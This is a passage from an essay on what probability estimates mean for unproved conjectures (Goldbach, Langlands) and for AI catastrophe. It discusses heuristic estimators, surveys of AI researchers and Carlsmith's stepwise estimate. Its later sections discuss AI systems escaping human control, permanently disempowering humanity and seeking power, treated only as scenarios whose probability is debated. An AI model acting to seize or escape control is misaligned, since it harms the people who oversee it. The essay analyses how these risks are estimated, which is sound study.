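He also explains how evidence can partially support something that must be true. Before the Greeks proved theorems about triangles, people could measure many triangles with three equal sides, find three equal angles each time, and expect the same of the next one. The later proof did not make that reasoning bad. His defence of the reasoning is good, but it doesn't show how to write partial support as a probability, because the axioms require a probability of 1 for any conclusion that the evidence entails.

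### How much checking cases is worth

In 2007 the philosopher Alan Baker asked how much of mathematicians' confidence in Goldbach's conjecture comes from checking individual even numbers, and how much should. According to Gowers, Baker's answer to both questions was "not much". One reason is that every number anyone can check is tiny, since almost all whole numbers are larger. By contrast, a biologist who has looked at a million ravens has at least some chance of having seen a typical one.

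Gowers thinks this objection matters only when there is reason to suspect that small numbers are unrepresentative, as there sometimes is in number theory. The standard estimate for the number of primes up to x is too high for every x that anyone has computed, but J. E. Littlewood proved that it is too low for some larger x. Franklin adds that the objection has less force against modest predictions, because a long run of successes may be good evidence about the next number even if it is weak evidence about all numbers.

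The logician Kurt Gödel thought that people could estimate the probability of a conjecture by checking cases of it. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* quotes his example, the claim that for every n, at least one digit of π between the n-th and the n²-th is not 0. Gödel said the probability of this claim approaches 1 as people verify it for larger n. George Boolos doubted that it made sense to ask at which n the probability would pass 0.999.

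If the digits of π behave like random digits, we can estimate a probability for Boolos's question. There is one digit between the 2nd and the 4th, and it isn't 0. There are five between the 3rd and the 9th, and the chance that all five are 0 is 1 in 100,000. For n = 4 there are eleven digits, so this and later cases add almost nothing to the chance of a stretch of only 0s. After checking only n = 2, the probability that every stretch contains a nonzero digit is therefore already about 0.99999. Nearly all of that probability comes from assuming randomness rather than from checking digits.

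### Goldbach's conjecture with random primes

A similar calculation is possible for Goldbach's conjecture. By the time Gowers wrote, computers had verified it up to 4 × 10¹⁸. For an even number n of about that size, the calculation treats each whole number near n as if it were prime with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. The natural logarithm of 4 × 10¹⁸ is about 42.8, so roughly one number in 43 is prime.

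There are n/2, or 2 × 10¹⁸, ways to split n into two whole numbers. Under the assumption of independence, both parts are prime with probability 1/42.8², or about 1 in 1,835. The expected number of ways to write n as a sum of two primes is therefore:

2 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 1,835 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵

This is slightly too low, because smaller numbers are prime more often. For n to be an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, every one of these splits must fail. The chance of that is:

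(1 − 1/1,835)^(2 × 10¹⁸) ≈ e^(−1.1 × 10¹⁵)

Written out, it is a decimal point followed by about 470 trillion zeros.

The expected number of exceptions beyond the checked range is the sum of the chances for all larger even numbers, of which there are infinitely many. Each step to the next even number increases the expected number of ways by about 0.0005, which makes the chance of an exception about 0.05% smaller. If the terms kept shrinking at that rate, they would add up to about 2,000 times the first term. They shrink more slowly as n grows, but by then they are too small to matter. Multiplying by 2,000 removes only three or four of the 470 trillion zeros, so the expected number of exceptions is still negligible.

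The same formula predicts only about 2.4 ways for n = 100, which gives a 9% chance of an exception. For n = 10,000 it predicts about 59 ways, and the chance is below 10⁻²⁵. If the primes were random, nearly all the risk of an exception would be among the first few thousand numbers, and checking up to 10,000 would have been enough. The trillions of later checks are useful mainly as tests of whether the primes behave like random numbers.

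The assumption is false in its simplest form. For an odd number near 4 × 10¹⁸, the calculation would again predict about 10¹⁵ ways to write it as a sum of two primes. But an odd number has at most one, because two odd primes add up to an even number, so one of the primes must be 2. Gowers describes a better model, which first excludes numbers with small divisors and then raises the probability that each remaining number is prime. It predicts, for example, that even multiples of 3 have about twice as many ways as other even numbers. Tables of the actual counts match these predictions closely, and Gowers finds the agreement so convincing that he sees virtually no room for doubt about the conjecture.

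This answers Baker's worry about small numbers better than more checking would. The number of ways to write an even number n as a sum of two primes tends to grow with n, so if small even numbers are unrepresentative, it is because they are the most likely counterexamples. The model also makes precise predictions about other questions, such as how many pairs of primes differ by 2, and these are correct as far as anyone has tested them.

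The calculation is still not a proof. The primes are what is left after removing the multiples of 2, then of 3, then of 5 and so on, and each removal follows a strict pattern. For some enormous n, these patterns might combine so that n − p is not prime for any prime p less than n. The calculation assumes that this never happens, which a proof would have to show.

The 470 trillion zeros therefore shouldn't appear in anyone's credence in Goldbach's conjecture. If a mathematician thinks there is a 1% chance that some unknown structure in the primes produces an exception, her credence is 99%, and it would still be 99% if the calculation had produced only 20 zeros.

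### Probabilities about reasons

The calculation covers the possibility that Goldbach's conjecture fails by accident, and Gowers's own proposal covers failure for a reason. He suggests that when mathematicians call a conjecture probable, they are mainly judging whether a certain kind of argument exists, though that argument might fall short of a rigorous proof.

He relies on a no-coincidence principle, which holds that very striking coincidences in mathematics always have an explanation. For example, e raised to the power π√163 is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925. There is no obvious reason for a number built from e, π and a square root to be that close to a whole number, but advanced number theory explains it. The broader no-miracle principle covers surprises that have no natural probability. If P equalled NP, for instance, then because multiplying two primes is easy, recovering them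 from their product would also be easy, and that would need an explanation.

The argument for Goldbach's conjecture is then that an even number greater than 2 that wasn't the sum of two primes would be too unlikely a coincidence to happen without a reason. Such a reason probably doesn't exist, so the conjecture is probably true.

Evidence supports the conjecture by making it harder to imagine a reason for it to fail. If mathematicians knew only that the conjecture held up to some large number, the reason would have to explain why a pattern lasts a long time and then breaks, and they know some reasons like that. But the number of solutions also matches the random model, so the reason would have to leave every tested case looking random and then remove about 10¹⁵ or more expected solutions at once. Gowers argues that a structure capable of this would probably have left traces elsewhere.

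The argument works only for natural statements. Gowers invents a rival conjecture that no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is a sum of two primes but every other even number greater than 2 is. All the checked cases fit it, because the exceptions are far beyond the reach of any computer. But nobody believes it, and the no-miracle principle explains why. The rival would be false if the primes just went on behaving normally, which would take no miracle. Gowers suggests that a statement is less natural the more it depends on constants unrelated to its subject, such as 2^1,000,000,000 in a claim about sums of primes. He admits that he has no complete definition, and that further knowledge can make an odd-looking statement natural.

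Gowers gives an example of this that happens to produce a figure of about 95%. Straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, and no three lines cross at the same place. With one, two, three, four and five points, the circle is divided into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces. A short argument shows that the number of pieces can't keep doubling. The simplest formula that fits the five values and grows slowly enough gives 31 pieces for six points. Based on his experience of counting problems, some with neat formulas and some without, Gowers puts the chance of an exact formula of this type at 75%. If there isn't one, he gives the count for six points a one-in-six chance of being 31 anyway. The count is 31, so by Bayes' rule the probability that there is such a formula rises to 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 1/6) = 18/19.

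The 75% is close to a frequency, since it estimates the share of similar counting problems that have neat formulas. Gowers wants to read the judgement about Goldbach's conjecture in the same way. Asking whether there is a reason for an exception, instead of whether the conjecture is true, doesn't by itself explain the probability, because the reason also either exists or doesn't. Gowers therefore treats the imagined miracle as one of a class, and takes "there is probably no reason" to mean that few miracles in the class have explanations.

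Gowers partly answers the question "what does 95% mean?" and partly replaces it with the difficult question of which class to choose. Someone who sees e^(π√163) as an arbitrary combination of familiar numbers will think it very unlikely to be almost a whole number, but someone who knows that 163 has a special role in number theory will put it in a different class and be less sure. Nobody has listed the miracles that resemble a failure of Goldbach's conjecture, let alone counted how many have explanations. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* raises a related problem. The best number for a single statement is 1 or 0, whichever is correct, so only a method that assigns numbers to a whole set of statements can be better or worse.

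A mathematician can have a credence of 0.95 in a conjecture without choosing a reference class, because her choices between betting on the conjecture and betting on a draw from an urn would reveal it. Gowers's account is more useful for explaining why some evidence should change that credence a lot and other evidence hardly at all.

### Attempts to mechanise the reasoning

A computer can check a proof without judgement, and it would be useful to have a program that did the same for arguments like the one about random primes. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out what such a program would have to do. Their heuristic estimator would take a statement and any set of arguments about it, and return a probability. It would treat two events as independent until an argument showed how they were related.

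One of their examples is the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, which Fermat proved has no solution in positive whole numbers. Ignore the proof and let b be no larger than a. Then a⁴ + b⁴ lies between a⁴ and 2a⁴, a range that contains a⁴ whole numbers. It takes a different values there, one for each b. The range also contains about 0.19a fourth powers, because c must lie between a and 1.19a. If the two sets of numbers were unrelated, the expected number of overlaps would be a × 0.19a ÷ a⁴, or 0.19 ÷ a². Adding this up for every a, with the count of fourth powers rounded down each time, gives a 2.8% chance of a solution. Further considerations change the estimate:

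| Consideration added | Estimated chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| Independence only | 2.8% |
| A direct check finds no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| Any solution with a common factor comes from a smaller one | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

There is in fact no solution, so two of these correct observations made the estimate worse, but checking more small cases quickly lowers it. After a modest number of checks, the method gives a 99.99% chance that no power above the third has a solution.

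The method fails for cubes. It gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution and predicts about three solutions with a and b below a million, but there are none. Any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, so the chances that the method treats as independent are all the same chance. Taking this into account lowers the estimate from 1 to 0. A cruder failure concerns pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, such as 2 and 3. Assuming independence, there should be infinitely many, but one number in each pair is even, so there are no others.

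Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities measure only the uncertainty due to chance. The probabilities don't account for the possibility that someone will notice an overlooked connection, which is also the source of the remaining doubt about Goldbach's conjecture.

The method has had successes. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that no three positive fourth powers add up to a fourth power. The independence argument predicts infinitely many but rare counterexamples, and in 1988 Noam Elkies found one. From a sample of Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory, Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they were judging their own arguments.

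Estimating probabilities is difficult even for simple logic circuits. In one small circuit with three random inputs, treating every step as independent gives a 30/64 chance that the output is 1, but the true probability is 2/8. The two signals that meet at the last step share an input, so they are not independent. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and an irrelevant argument should not change its estimate. They know of no estimator with all six, and their best attempt often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

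They also expect that true arguments could make even an ideal estimator less accurate. Suppose three unknown numbers are each 1 or −1, so the best estimate of their total is 0. A proof that one of them is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the total is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone could do this on purpose by choosing which proofs to present. Another kind of procedure, called a logical inductor, gives mathematical statements probabilities that change over time, and it learns from experience which predictions to rely on. It can't replace a heuristic estimator, because a good argument would not by itself change the probability it assigns to a conjecture.

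Later work has clarified the goal without reaching it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says that such arguments are common in number theory and computer science, but that few people had tried to formalise the rules behind them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it estimates that there are 1,000 twin primes in some range, and the same arguments suggest that this is 50 too low on average, its estimate should have been 1,050. The paper explores several ways of making the principle exact. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which leads this research, still describes a heuristic estimator as a "hypothetical algorithm" in its summary of the work.

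### The Langlands conjectures

The Langlands conjectures are supported by several of the same kinds of evidence as the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have proved special cases, including the one Wiles needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem itself adds little evidence because Wiles's proof relied on that case, and a consequence is a separate test only if it is confirmed another way. The 2024 proof of a major case of the geometric version supports the original conjectures by analogy.

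Mathematicians also gain confidence from matches that would be very unlikely to occur by chance. In the list made from x³ = 2, the entries 2, 0 and −1 appear for about 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 of the primes. Two unrelated lists with those proportions would agree at any one prime with probability 1/36 + 1/4 + 1/9, or about 39%, and at 100 primes in a row with probability about 10⁻⁴¹. Anyone who saw the list agree with its partner at the first 100 primes could be sure there was a reason for the match.

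But this probability concerns one equation, and the Langlands conjectures cover vastly more. A random model strongly favours Goldbach's conjecture, because random numbers would almost certainly behave as the conjecture predicts for primes. It would make the Langlands conjectures almost certainly false, because they predict exact agreement where random lists would differ. Mathematicians believe them because they think a deep structure lies behind the known matches, and no model gives the probability that this structure extends to every case. Christiano, Neyman and Xu doubted they could find an independence argument for some unsolved problems, which were mainly of this more advanced type or needed an expert to assess.

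Pólya's rules still apply, but mathematicians have to guess the inputs. Suppose a number theorist starts with a credence of 0.5 in a general Langlands conjecture, and a colleague proves a special case. If she thinks the special case would have had a 30% chance of being true if the general conjecture were false, her credence rises to 0.77. If she thinks the chance was 80%, it rises only to 0.56. The 80% estimate may well be more reasonable, because mathematicians prove the cases their methods can reach, and those may be the cases most likely to be true whether or not the general conjecture is.

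Many number theorists could not make this judgement themselves. Franklin points out that mathematicians rely on respected experts for results they can't check, and they rely on them for evidence about conjectures too. Someone outside the field who says "95%" may mostly be repeating the confidence of a few specialists, so twenty such answers are much weaker evidence than twenty independent judgements.

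One could follow Gowers's approach and ask how often broad, unifying conjectures with this much support have turned out to be true. Geometrization would count as a success, as would Weil's conjectures about a large class of zeta functions, which other mathematicians finished proving in the 1970s. But there are few such conjectures, the successes are easier to remember than the failures, and people could reasonably disagree about which ones are similar enough to the Langlands conjectures to count.

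## What statement the number is attached to

Anyone who wants to count how often broad conjectures like Langlands's succeed must first define success. The same problem arises for AI doom. If nobody can say which outcomes would make a statement true, a 10% credence in it can't be accurate or inaccurate.

### The clarity test

Decision analysts, who help organisations make choices under uncertainty, use the clarity test to check whether a statement is precise enough to be given a probability. Ronald Howard, one of the field's founders, proposed imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and future but won't guess what a question means. A statement passes if she could say whether it is true without asking for an explanation. "Our new product will do well" fails because she would know about every sale and still not know what the company means by "well". "We will sell at least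 10,000 units by 31 December 2027" comes much closer, though she might ask whether returned units count.

According to the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, a clear distinction divides every possible outcome into groups that don't overlap. SmartOrg's textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) sensibly covers the clairvoyant before it covers assigning numbers.

A statement can pass the clairvoyant test even if no real person will ever find out whether it is true. The claim that Cleopatra ate an even number of grapes passes, and so does Goldbach's conjecture if the clairvoyant knows mathematics too. But Howard points out in *Response to Comments on Howard (2004)* that the clairvoyant can't supply the probability. She already knows whether the statement is true, so a probability is useful only to people who know less than she does.

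### What "doom" leaves open

To say whether AI will doom humanity, the clairvoyant would first need to know what would count as doom. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines extinction as no living member of *Homo sapiens* remaining. The collapse of civilisation doesn't qualify, because people live in many places and some of them could adapt. Even the loss of every population able to reproduce doesn't qualify. If an AI system killed all but 300 people in 2035 and the last survivor died in 2090, with no children born in between, a forecast of extinction by 2036 would have been wrong.

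An existential catastrophe is different from human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as an outcome that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People could survive indefinitely under the control of machines, which would probably be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. If machines replaced humanity and built a civilisation as good as any that people would have built, humans would be extinct, but this might not be an existential catastrophe, because the machines might count as intelligent life originating on Earth.

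The clairvoyant could describe every detail of either future, but she would need a standard of value to say how much potential it had lost. The word "permanently" is easier for her, since she can see all of the future, but no one else could wait long enough to confirm that people will never recover.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that writers use "doom" to mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. It lists individual estimates without saying which meaning each person intended, including 46% for Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who co-wrote the paper on heuristic estimators. In a 2023 blog post, Christiano had given 46% as the probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and 20% as the probability that most humans die in that period. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s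 human extinction warning*, quotes a newer statement by Christiano about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people might also survive.

The clairvoyant would also need a deadline. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) and The Irish Times both change Hubinger's deadline from ten years to 2030. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. Someone who gives no deadline may mean the chance that it ever happens.

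Hubinger's claim also left open what counts as AI causing the catastrophe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, uses four causes listed by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues: malicious use, competitive pressure, organisational failure and loss of control over AI. A researcher who thinks of doom as machines escaping human control might count only the last, while another might count all four.

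Finally, the number may be conditional. Some people give the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, while others give that probability on the assumption that someone builds AI far more capable than people. The unconditional figure also depends on what the forecaster expects people to do about the danger. A reader of the commentator Richard Hanania's newsletter points out that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Citing their low numbers as a reason not to regulate AI would be a mistake, since the numbers may be low only because these forecasters expect regulation.

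*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows how much such a condition can matter. This 2026 study asked 272 experts about several kinds of AI risk, and asked them separately to suppose that organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. With the mitigation efforts, only five stayed above 10%. (The catastrophes in this study were far smaller than extinction. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough.)

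A condition such as "if there is no further safety effort" is ambiguous. People might stop working on safety because they had discovered that the danger was small. Learning that they had stopped would then be reassuring, even though stopping would not make AI any safer. So a researcher who gives a conditional figure should say whether she means the risk she would estimate after learning that safety work had ended, or the risk if someone ended it tomorrow.

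### One person, three numbers

Suppose a researcher is thinking about the rest of this century. She uses "advanced AI" to mean systems that do almost all work better than people, and "catastrophe" to mean that AI kills everyone or permanently disempowers humanity.

| What happens this century | Her probability | Chance of catastrophe if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds advanced AI | 20% | 0% | 0% |
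| Someone builds it, after further safety effort | 56% | 5% | 2.8% |
| Someone builds it, with no further safety effort | 24% | 30% | 7.2% |

The contributions add up to 10%, which is her probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. She thinks one in five of these catastrophes would kill everyone and the others would leave people alive but powerless, so her probability of extinction is 2%. She puts the danger from advanced AI at 30% if there is no further safety effort.

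The press could report all three numbers as her p(doom), and a reader might take them for the views of an optimist, a moderate and a pessimist. Matching numbers can be just as misleading. If a colleague also says 10% but means extinction alone, his estimate of the chance of extinction is five times hers.

She could give more figures. Given only that someone builds advanced AI, her probability of catastrophe is 10% ÷ 80%, or 12.5%. Her probability of extinction within ten years is at most 2%, and probably much less.

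### What wording does to survey answers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about these risks since 2016. Its surveys are useful here because people from the same population were asked several versions of the question. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a round with 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Four of the questions concerned extinction or something similar, and each respondent got two of them, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

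Three of the four asked directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in what was supposed to cause it and by when:

| Cause and deadline in the 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
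| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median answer to the question about control was twice as high as the median for the more general question, when it should have been no higher. If people's inability to control AI leads to extinction, then AI advances have led to extinction, so the general statement must be at least as probable. Different researchers answered the two questions, so the medians don't show that any individual was incoherent.

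Chance is an unlikely explanation. Kauk reports a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for the answers to the general question. If the answers about control were equally spread out, the means of two random groups of these sizes would typically differ by about 1.1 points, but they differed by 3.2. A more likely explanation is that the words "inability to control" describe a way for the catastrophe to happen, and people often find a specific story more believable than a general statement that includes it. The 100-year deadline lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which could be chance.

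In the fourth question, AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". "Extremely bad" had a median of 5%, the same as in the 2016 round, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports. It is also surprising that this median was no higher than the one for the general question, since respondents were to assume that the technology exists and could count outcomes less severe than extinction.

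AI Impacts collected the answers for its next round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median for the general question doubled in 14 months, from 5% to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The median can jump because most people answer in round numbers. The three direct questions drew 1,489 answers in the 2024 round, and Portfolio reports that 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If 2% of the researchers had said 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. For 2023, AI Impacts says that between a third and a half gave 10% or more, depending on the question. So a modest change in opinion or wording can move the median from one popular answer to the next. In 2023, a change in wording moved the median as far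 as it moved over those 14 months.

Wording also affects when researchers expect advanced AI, which matters for any p(doom) that is conditional on someone building it. In the 2024 round, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys.

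The effect of wording is harder to isolate when comparing surveys of different groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event the general question, with a note about AI advancing "unimpeded". The mean answer was 50.5%. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and more than two years had passed since the 2023 survey. The study lists all of these as possible reasons for the difference, so the comparison can't show how much of it is due to the word "unimpeded".

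People who cite the surveys often shorten the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls the 14.4% mean an estimate of "extinction risk", though respondents were also counting permanent disempowerment. If they reasoned like the researcher in the example above, most of the 14.4% was for disempowerment.

Better wording would not end the disagreement, much of which is probably about AI. All 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023 read the same sentence, and Kauk reports that the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Some of them must have understood "severe disempowerment" or the unstated conditions differently, but this is unlikely to explain the whole range.

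### Which Langlands conjectures?

A clairvoyant who knew all of mathematics could say whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, but she would need a list of the Langlands conjectures before she could say whether they are true. Suppose the list had 50 conjectures and a number theorist was 99% sure of each. If the conjectures were independent, the number theorist should be only about 61% sure that all of them are true. To be 95% sure of the whole list, the number theorist would need to be about 99.9% sure of each one.

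The Langlands conjectures are not independent, because mathematicians think a common structure lies behind them. If that structure exists, most of them are probably true. Even so, a person's credence that all of them are true can't be higher than her credence in the one she trusts least. Her credence can be much higher if by "the Langlands conjectures are true" she means that the main ones are true, or that most of them are.

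The list of conjectures also changes as mathematicians prove some and add others. Around 2000, Michael Harris and Richard Taylor, and separately Guy Henniart, proved a local version, which concerns one prime at a time, for the most important class of symmetry groups. At about the same time, Laurent Lafforgue proved a version in which functions replace ordinary numbers. Once mathematicians accept a proof, only the remaining conjectures are uncertain. Someone who said "95%" in 1990 and says it again today is therefore assigning that probability to a different set of conjectures.

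Mathematicians have also had to amend some statements in this area after finding them false. In 1916 Srinivasa Ramanujan studied a sequence of whole numbers that begins 1, −24, 252, and conjectured that for every prime p, the p-th number is no larger in size than 2p^(11/2). For p = 2, the limit is about 90.5 and the number is −24. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in 1974. By then mathematicians had generalised it to a vast collection of the symmetrical functions in Langlands's work.

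In 1979 Roger Howe and Ilya Piatetski-Shapiro published counterexamples to this generalised Ramanujan conjecture, which were functions for one symplectic and one unitary group of matrices that break the expected limit. Mathematicians now restrict the conjecture to functions that are "generic", a property the counterexamples lack. For general linear groups, the class that Harris, Taylor, Henniart and Lafforgue worked on, all the relevant functions are generic, so the conjecture did not need to change. Langlands had shown that the conjecture for these groups would follow from his own conjectures. The restricted version is still unproved.

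Something similar happened to the geometric Langlands conjecture. Its early form, which its proposers called a "best hope", was that two large mathematical structures match exactly. This is false in general because one of the structures was too small. Dima Arinkin and Dennis Gaitsgory enlarged it in the 2010s, and in 2024 Gaitsgory, Sam Raskin and seven colleagues announced a proof of the amended conjecture. If a mathematician had bought a ticket in 2005 that paid £1 if the geometric Langlands conjecture was true, she could reasonably claim the money now, but the bookmaker could also reasonably refuse to pay because the 2005 version was false.

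A credence in "Langlands" might be a credence in the conjectures as they are written today, or in whatever mathematicians would replace them with if they failed. Suppose a number theorist gives a 70% chance that today's versions are all correct, a 25% chance that some are false but need only a modest repair, and a 5% chance that the whole idea breaks down somewhere. She could say she is 70% sure, if she means today's versions, or 95% sure, if she also counts versions with modest repairs.

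The two readings respond to evidence very differently. If someone finds a counterexample to one of today's versions, her credence that they are all correct drops to 0. Her credence that they are correct or repairable becomes 25 ÷ 30, or about 83%. (This assumes that the counterexample doesn't reveal which kind of failure it is.)

The reading that allows repairs is probably closer to what number theorists care about, since they hope to understand why the known matches occur rather than defend a particular wording. But it needs a limit on what counts as a repair. If mathematicians could add any exception and keep the name, the conjecture could never be refuted, and a credence of 100% would be correct but would give no information about numbers. A reasonable limit might be that the new version must still imply the main cases mathematicians hoped to prove, though experts could disagree about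 which cases those are.

### Three replies to vagueness

One response is to set rules for what will count as the event, which forecasters call resolution criteria. Caplan and Yudkowsky did this by betting on whether biological humans will still be around in 2030. That is easy to check, but it leaves out disempowerment. If machines permanently took control in 2029 and left people alive, Caplan would win the bet even though many people would call that outcome doom.

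Even careful criteria can leave cases out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defined a "severe" financial loss as between $100 million and $10 billion, and a "catastrophic" one as at least $100 billion. A loss of $50 billion fits neither category, though the *Handbook of Decision Analysis* requires categories to cover every case.

Sometimes the criteria replace the event with people's opinions about it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, asked them what share of the panel would later say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. The average answer was 23%. A discussion under the forum post *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and changed the wording after readers objected. The two can differ widely, because the average would be 23% even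 if every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and that most would choose something else.

A number theorist asked about the Langlands conjectures could name a particular paper and give her credence that every conjecture in it is true as written. A small slip in one definition could then make her wrong about the paper, even if she was right about everything that interested her. In general, stipulating criteria makes a statement clear, but it may no longer be the statement people wanted to know about.

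Someone who doesn't want to choose one reading can average over several. If the AI researcher thinks a questioner is equally likely to mean extinction (2%), any catastrophe (10%), or catastrophe given no further safety effort (30%), she can answer with the average, 14%. This is sensible if the questioner has a definite meaning in mind and she can't ask what it is. The 14% is then her credence that whatever the questioner means will come true, with the conditional reading treated as if its condition held.

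But often the questioner means nothing more definite than "doom", and then no weights are correct. With weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, the same beliefs give 8%. A listener can't recover her beliefs from "14%" or "8%", and neither figure is her credence in any event she has described. She would tell the listener more by giving all three probabilities and saying which event each one refers to.

One can also reject the demand for clarity on the grounds that people often believe vague statements to a degree. A person can be fairly sure that next summer will be hot without deciding what temperature counts as hot. Vagueness matters only in borderline cases. If a researcher gives 9% to futures that anyone would call doom, 89% to futures that nobody would, and 2% to futures in between, the vagueness of "doom" can change her answer by at most two percentage points.

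This seems right to me as a defence of ordinary speech, but it leaves some problems. If the future turns out to be borderline, there is no agreed way to settle a bet on doom or calculate a Brier score. It is also unclear why her credences in "doom" and "not doom" should add up to 1, since she gives only 98% to the clear cases. And the borderline share could be far larger than 2%. People might gradually hand over decisions to AI systems, keep the legal right to take them back, and never use it. A researcher who expects something like this can't clearly say whether humanity will be disempowered, however confident she is about what will happen. The number theorist has the same problem with conjectures that fail and are then repaired. Her borderline share is 25%, which is the difference between saying 70% and saying 95%.

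## How estimates of AI catastrophe are produced

Once a researcher has decided exactly which catastrophe she means, she could try to estimate its probability by looking at similar cases in the past, as an insurer would, or by listing the things that have to go wrong and multiplying their probabilities, as an engineer would. People have tried both methods for AI, but many published figures come from someone who thought about the arguments and then judged how likely a catastrophe seemed.

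### Past frequencies

To use a frequency, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to guide the forecast. Often there are several possible classes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had left the euro by 2015, but a forecaster could have used failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency as the reference class.

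Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI has little precedent. They list three classes of past events that people have compared it to: animal extinctions, transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. They object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The choice of reference class can also determine the estimate. If a typical mammal species lasts a million years, the chance that ours dies out in a given 75-year period is about 1 in 13,000. A pessimist could instead count the other human species that lived at the same time as ours, such as the Neanderthals. All of them are extinct, so the frequency is 100%. The mammal estimate leaves out everything new about AI, and the 100% estimate depends on the assumption that advanced AI would be to us what we were to the Neanderthals,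 which is much of what people disagree about.

Asteroid impacts show how the probability of a catastrophe can be estimated without a precedent. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can see how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. Suppose, for illustration, that each century has 1,000 impacts of some size, 100 with ten times the energy and 10 with a hundred times the energy. If the pattern continues, an impact with a million times the energy happens about once every 100,000 years. Scientists can also estimate how much energy an impact would need to cause a global catastrophe. The extrapolation is reasonable because the same physical process produces small and large impacts.

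Extrapolating from past events is much less reliable when people cause them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tries extrapolating from a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in deaths divides the chance of such an attack by the same factor. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years.

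titotal advises readers not to take this seriously. The data cover about three tenfold increases in deaths, and the extrapolation needs seven more. The exponent, which determines how steeply the chance falls, also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Over seven tenfold increases, the difference between those exponents changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. The same method would work even worse for AI, because it has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and those deaths involve present systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

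### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the engineer's method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks such as research, strategy or hacking. He divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The last two columns show how the final result changes if only one step's probability is ten percentage points lower or higher.

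| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Result if 10 points lower | Result if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
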